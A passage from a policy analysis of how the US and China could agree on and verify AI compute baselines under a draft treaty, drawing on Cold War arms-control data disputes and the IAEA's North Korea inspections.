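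The limit on new runs is well below the compute Chinese companies already use. Pre-training took more than three times the limit for DeepSeek's V3 and nearly ten times for V4-Pro. The public record shows this, but it is much weaker on the further training of existing models. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 15 trillion tokens in addition to K2's, that step took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 29 times the draft's limit for such work. Outsiders usually couldn't tell whether a company's reinforcement learning had exceeded that limit.

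The gap is widest for hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted only systems with at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance, which meant about 2,000 H100 equivalents by March 2025. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, as Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster just below that size could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in six days, while 16 H100s would need two years.

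The two thresholds would also drift further apart over time. The cutoff under the study's 1 percent rule rises with the size of the largest cluster. Measured against Colossus 2, it would now exclude clusters of up to almost 15,000 H100e, although Epoch AI's fixed minimum of 1,000 avoids this. A treaty threshold would have to fall, because reaching a given level of ability takes less compute each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold a year, which is one reason their draft also restricts research into better training methods.

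The draft would use compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, intelligence and whistleblower tips to find clusters, rather than rely on public trackers. It still anticipates trouble with small sites. It describes clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find and those of 10,000 as probably easy, treats 1,000 as uncertain, and says detection may become quite difficult below 100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because the data centres of concern may not be reliably detectable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters.

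The draft's main text gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100e, but an appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100e, which reflects the difficulty of finding them.

Public undercounting does affect one part of the plan. The appendix assumes a distribution of cluster sizes, fitted to the data from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, to show that registering the largest clusters first would quickly bring most chips under supervision. Those data include very little of ByteDance's or Tencent's hardware and nothing below the study's minimum size, and they can't show whether the missing Chinese chips are scattered or concentrated. Registration in China would be slower than the appendix suggests if owners have spread these chips over many small sites, perhaps because they smuggled them, and faster if the chips are in a few huge company clusters.

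For this kind of treaty, the number of chips inspectors miss matters more than the percentage. If China has 2 million H100e and inspectors find 99 percent of them, the remaining 20,000 could complete a prohibited run in about 14 hours, provided someone could connect them. The same 1 percent error would be trivial in a treaty based on national shares.

The draft contains several rules against hiding chips. Countries may not split up clusters to get below the limit, and broken chips count as working ones until someone destroys them under supervision. Governments could also offer to buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity at registered sites, which would give companies a reason to come forward. Since no country's allowance depends on its declared total, nobody gains from declaring more chips than they have, but there is still an incentive to hide them.

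### Errors that point both ways

A better search for Chinese clusters or models would reduce an undercount, but it would not make compute estimates based on test scores more accurate. Those estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average and can be too high or too low. With an error of that size, a run of exactly 10^24 FLOP could be estimated at as little as 4.5 × 10^23 or as much as 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and some errors are larger. An estimate inside that range is therefore poor evidence that a developer broke a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

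How much this matters depends on where the limit is. Estimates for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max run from 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP upward, so it is unclear whether the model passed the European threshold of 10^25. There is little doubt that it would exceed the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft, because even the lowest estimate, divided by 2.2, is nearly twice that limit.

Scattered errors can also bias the count of models above a limit, because there are usually more models just below it than above it. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and 30 models used 6 × 10^24 while 10 used 1.7 × 10^25. If half of the estimates in each group are 2.2 times too high and the other half 2.2 times too low, 15 of the smaller models will appear to be over the limit and five of the larger ones under it. The count will then be 20 instead of 10. National totals can also be too high, since overestimating a run by a factor of 2.2 adds more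 than underestimating it by the same factor takes away. If half of a country's compute came from runs overestimated by that factor and half from runs underestimated by it, its total would be a third too high.

Both effects would lead to overcounting a country whose developers disclose little. They might happen to offset some of the missing Chinese models, but they apply equally to closed American models. The scatter is also a problem for a treaty that requires a 30 percent cut, because anyone estimating a single company's training compute from test scores would miss a reduction of that size.

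### How suspicion affects the talks

In 2026 the argument over whether to slow AI development depended partly on how far ahead the United States was. Qian quotes Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, those projects will overtake them. On this view, an estimate of China's compute helps determine how long the United States could wait without being overtaken.

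The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold computing advantage is worth a lead of about 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If Chinese laboratories had twice as much compute as the estimate assumes, the lead from compute would shrink to just under ten months.

That calculation predicts a lead from inputs. Test scores measure the lead more directly, and discovering unrecorded Chinese chips wouldn't improve the scores of existing Chinese models. It would mean that their developers had needed more compute to reach those scores, so their methods would look less efficient. An American negotiator's main concern should be how fast China could use the extra chips to catch up during a slowdown.

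Qian doubts that better numbers would settle the matter. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer, and she thought American policy implied that a larger lead is always better. She argues that Chinese models consistently test months behind, but that many people suspect China has some advantage the tests miss. They point, for instance, to its electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States. Industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and power can't replace advanced chips, so anyone who inferred hidden computing from China's electricity generation would overestimate China. Her evidence about Washington comes from conversations on one trip, but it fits a debate in which people cite China's progress as a reason to reject regulation, regardless of the measurements.

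Scher and colleagues expect each country to suspect the other of hiding chips, and they think this could undermine the whole agreement even if both declarations were honest. They also estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so neither side could easily make up for the other's absence.

China would have its own reasons to distrust a baseline taken from public data. A cap that raised the American advantage from 2.5:1 to 5:1 would be bad for China, and Chinese negotiators would know this from their own figures. American negotiators might see the objection as an attempt to inflate the baseline. China could prove its point by revealing the missing clusters, but it might be unwilling to do so before it had a deal.

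MIRI suggests that the United States and China disclose information about their most important AI systems and hardware before they negotiate binding limits. Even a truthful disclosure could look dishonest. If China declared 2 million H100e within its borders, Americans who had read ChinaTalk's April estimate of 2.8 million might conclude that it was hiding 800,000, even though that estimate also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

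## How could two rival states agree on the numbers?

Governments have argued before over starting figures for soldiers, missile launchers and plutonium. The outcomes depended a good deal on how easy each was to count.

### Soldiers in Central Europe

In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, opened talks in Vienna on mutual and balanced force reductions (MBFR) in Central Europe. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes how a dispute over data delayed the talks.

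NATO wanted each side to cut its ground troops to about 700,000, and estimated that the Warsaw Pact had 925,000 in the area. The East gave no figure until June 1976, when it declared 805,000. NATO's updated estimate was more than 150,000 higher. The East would have had to withdraw 105,000 soldiers by its own count, and more than 260,000 by NATO's. In 1978 the East accepted the 700,000 ceiling, but only if NATO accepted its data. Both sides updated their figures in 1980, and the gap was still about 150,000.

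Different counting rules may explain some of the gap. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted people doing jobs that normally belong to ground forces. NATO asked for figures for each division so that it could trace the difference. The East replied that NATO was using the issue to find out how Eastern forces were organised.

NATO couldn't prove its own figure either. *MBFR Options* (Hill, 1983), a paper by American officials, reports that US intelligence couldn't count troops directly. Analysts observed units and inferred how many people each contained, much as Epoch AI infers the number of chips in a data centre from its cooling equipment. They had low confidence in their estimates for non-combat units, which made up about a quarter of the Pact's ground forces. The officials thought that inspecting a random sample of units would provide useful evidence, but not proof.

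The talks never produced an agreement, partly because the two sides disagreed about inspections and national limits as well as data. Bluth, a scholar who used newly opened archives, writes that the Eastern side wanted to keep its advantages while constraining West Germany's forces.

In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published detailed figures on its forces for the first time. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reports that it did so to counter estimates NATO had published in November. The new figures differed significantly from NATO's, but one US official called them "in the right ballpark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. NATO's estimates therefore helped to prompt a declaration, although they never became the agreed numbers. A new round of talks led to a treaty in 1990 that limited tanks, artillery and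 other equipment, which are easier to count than soldiers.

### Missile launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on numbers in SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty they signed in June 1979. A memorandum signed the same day, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online (FAS 1979), gives what each side had on 1 November 1978. The last two rows below follow from the memorandum's figures and the treaty's limit.

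| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers of intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers of submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| Cut needed to reach the 1981 limit of 2,250 | 34 | 254 |

The Soviet Union accepted a cut more than seven times as large as the American one. Each side also declared what it had on the day of signing. By then the number of Soviet land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles had risen from 576 to 608 in less than eight months. To keep the figures current, the treaty required both sides to report changes at every regular session of a joint commission.

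FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) has far more text on counting rules than on the numbers. Once either side had tested a type of launcher with multiple-warhead missiles, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. So did every intercontinental missile launcher in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The negotiators left 177 disused American launchers out of the count. They also gave the Soviet Union six months to alter 31 tanker aircraft so that observers could tell them apart from bombers.

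Some of these rules were designed to overcount, presumably because a satellite could identify a launcher more easily than the missile inside it. The treaty also banned both sides from deliberately hiding weapons from each other's satellites. The two sides agreed on the numbers, but as Brady notes, President Carter decided not to seek the Senate's approval, and the treaty never entered into force.

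### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, a first report on its nuclear material. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, according to an IAEA account on a UN website.

Inspectors sampled North Korea's plutonium and the waste from separating it. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's head, Hans Blix, compared the two to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch implied that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared and waste it hadn't shown inspectors. The analysis also suggested that the plutonium had been separated in several operations rather than one, but it couldn't show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

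Satellite pictures from another country then suggested where to look. Agency officials had visited a building that appeared to have one storey, but pictures taken during its construction showed another floor below ground. At a second site, someone had covered what looked like a waste store with earth and planted trees on it. Separating a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium.

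North Korea refused access. It argued that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency answered that its doubts came from the samples and North Korea's own statements, and that given those doubts it couldn't ignore the pictures. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement.

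The samples showed that the declaration was incomplete, and the pictures suggested where the missing material might be. Neither could replace a truthful declaration, because without access nobody could say how much plutonium North Korea had.

### What a compute declaration would list

A compute declaration would need to cover chips, large training runs and capacity rented abroad. The table uses China as the example, but the United States would have to declare the same things.

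| What China would declare | Chinese records that could supply it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at each site, by type, number and owner | Customs declarations, chipmakers' deliveries, company accounts, electricity meters | Sales of American chips, and buildings and cooling seen by satellite |
| Training runs above a threshold, with FLOP, dates, chips and any base model | Developers' computing logs | Parameter counts of open-weight models, and whether the reported figures fit together |
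| Chips rented abroad, by country, type and hours | Rental contracts and invoices | Audited spending, and the landlords' customer records if their governments share them |

It isn't clear how complete the Chinese records are. The official total of 788 EFLOPS suggests somebody already collects figures from computing centres. The register of AI services could supply developers' names, but not figures for their compute. Customs records wouldn't include smuggled chips, but the electricity meter at the site where they run would record their power use.

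Outsiders could check some lines of the declaration much better than others. ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for the chips China legally bought from foreign companies, so a declaration of 200,000 would need explaining. Trackers could hardly challenge a figure for Huawei's chips, because published estimates of its 2024 output differ by a factor of two and a half.

The two governments would also have to agree on what to count. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips. Measured by arithmetic speed, these equal only about 224,000 H100s, yet ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably more powerful than an H100 for answering users' queries. The H100 equivalent suits a treaty about training, but it would understate what the chips can do under a treaty that covers all AI use. Two governments that counted differently could disagree as badly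 as the diplomats in Vienna did, even if neither hid any chips.

A counting rule like those in SALT II could settle some of these arguments. Suppose a building contains both Huawei's 910B chips and its stronger 910Cs. The treaty could count every chip there as a 910C unless the owner let inspectors look inside. This would overstate the building's capacity, but the owner could avoid that by putting the weaker chips somewhere else.

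### Testing whether a declaration is complete

Inspectors could compare a company's declared chips with its declared training runs, as the IAEA compared plutonium with waste. At 35 percent utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million GPU-hours on H800s. If a company declared such a run and said it took 60 days on 2,000 of these chips, they could have supplied only 2.9 million GPU-hours. The company must have used about 3,600 more chips, owned or rented, unless one of the other figures was wrong.

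Inspectors could also compare the declared number of chips with the site's electricity use. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site implies about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. If the owner declared half the estimated chips but the meter showed the full 170 megawatts, inspectors would want to know what was using the rest. There might be an innocent explanation, such as older chips that use more power for the same work.

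A company that left out both a training run and the chips used for it would pass the first test. Plutonium carries physical traces of how it was made, but a chip holds no comparable record of last year's calculations, and a company can delete its logs. Inspectors could repeat part of a declared run from saved versions of the model, but this wouldn't reveal undeclared runs. A baseline of the hardware that exists on a given date would therefore be easier to test than one based on past training.

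Governments could also start cutting before they agree on totals. Hill considered a first step in which the United States would withdraw 13,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 30,000. Both sides would then promise not to add forces while they settled the data, and make the larger cuts afterwards. With agreed verification measures, US intelligence could confirm how many Soviet troops had left, even though it couldn't precisely count those who stayed. Similarly, inspectors could watch each country switch off 100,000 declared chips without knowing how many it had altogether.

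The American officials worried that if the data talks failed, it might be politically impossible to send the 13,000 soldiers back. Switching chips back on would be easier, provided nobody has destroyed them. However, a country with many undeclared chips would give up a smaller share of its capacity, so this first step would have to be small enough for its rival to accept that risk.

### Improving the public record now

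Trackers could improve their coverage of China without a treaty. The cheapest step would be to hire more staff who read Chinese. They could search with the terms that Chinese companies use, look beyond the first 100 results, and investigate developers that are on the service register but missing from the databases. Only two such analysts work on the main cluster list, so even a few more might make a difference. They would still find only published information, and staff who travel to China or have family there may face pressure over their work.

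Chinese research institutes could help with facts that are hard to learn from abroad, such as whether a computing centre's advertised speed refers to 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. Most of the legal risk would fall on the Chinese partners. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data that bear on national security or national interests. The authorities could decide that a list of chip locations is covered, especially if some of the chips were smuggled. Foreign researchers could reduce the risk by working with Chinese colleagues on definitions and methods and not asking for details of individual sites. Leaving their colleagues' names off a publication would protect them less, since the authorities could probably work out who had helped.

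Archiving is urgent because some Chinese sources became unusable after earlier reports cited them. Trackers could save a dated copy of every page when they first find it, which takes little effort. Publishing the copies might lead officials to remove similar pages, or expose the person who posted the original. Trackers could instead keep the copies private and publish a digital fingerprint of each file. If they later showed a file to a treaty body, the fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered the file since the fingerprint was published.

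Trackers could also publish a separate error range for each country. ChinaTalk already gives a 90 percent range for China's total, whose highest figure is less than three times its lowest. But in the same article, ChinaTalk says it is confident only that the number is right within an order of magnitude, and would be "shocked" if it were far more accurate than that, so the published range is probably too narrow. A range that is too narrow could do more harm than a single figure that everyone knows is rough, because negotiators might treat an honest declaration outside it as a lie. But if the range is very wide, each side can choose the end that suits it.

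A tracker kept in China would have better access and might be easier for Beijing to trust. If it drew on different sources from Epoch AI's, comparing the two lists would help estimate what both had missed. But the tracker would also depend on the Chinese government's tolerance, so foreigners would reasonably suspect it of omitting military or smuggled hardware.

An international body could keep the record instead, but it would need money, staff and both governments' consent. Even then, one side might not see it as neutral. North Korea accused IAEA officials of joining a hostile party's plot after the agency used another country's satellite pictures. A compute agency that took most of its information from American sources could expect the same complaint from China.

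Better staffing and archiving could begin immediately and would put few people in China at risk. Site-level collaboration would probably yield more information, but foreign researchers shouldn't ask Chinese colleagues to take that risk without some protection from their own government.

### Would Beijing accept a Western database?

China would have good reason to reject a Western database as its baseline, because Americans use the same information to enforce export controls. ChinaTalk presents its count partly as a way to judge how well the controls work, and calls for the US government to adopt mechanisms that "enable us to monitor our adversary", including checks on cloud companies' customers. The United States has blacklisted organisations after they announced new supercomputers, so a Chinese official who corrected an entry might be helping Washington decide which organisation to blacklist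 next.

China also couldn't check the entries properly while the researchers who compile the main cluster list withhold details of the Chinese sites. Uneven coverage could make a cap favour the United States. Beijing could fairly add that, because many Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, a baseline built on this record would use exact figures for China but guesses for the United States.

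The database could still be used to ask questions, despite these strong objections to using it as a baseline. A tracker might record a large new building with enough cooling for 80,000 H100e where China had declared nothing. The United States could ask what was inside, and China could answer from its own records. The tracker's estimate would have no legal force, and China could show that it was wrong. China could question the United States in the same way, and would have more entries to draw on, because most sites in Epoch AI's data-centre database are American.

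Questions are useful only if the other side has to answer them. The East resisted NATO's requests for more detailed figures for years, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from a treaty rather than open two sites. A compute treaty would need a joint commission to consider ambiguous situations, like the one in SALT II, and a right to visit a site if the answer was unconvincing. It could limit the number of visits each year to keep either side from using them to collect commercial or military secrets. A better database wouldn't solve the problem if Beijing refused even these terms.

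### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The two governments have begun official talks on AI, but they have announced no exchange of data on chips or training. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue that would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the dialogue, which is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, alongside a separate channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls it AI.

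On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could help each side measure what a model can do, but it wouldn't reveal how much compute was used to train it.

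Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Xi called for joint work against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

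BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which the other accounts don't mention. It also says that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. The White House hadn't yet published its own account when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared, and that account may still add something.

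The US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, announced three days before the meeting, makes it harder to include the chips China rents abroad in a future declaration, because a list of them would now also show Washington which data centres to investigate. The leaders are next due to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
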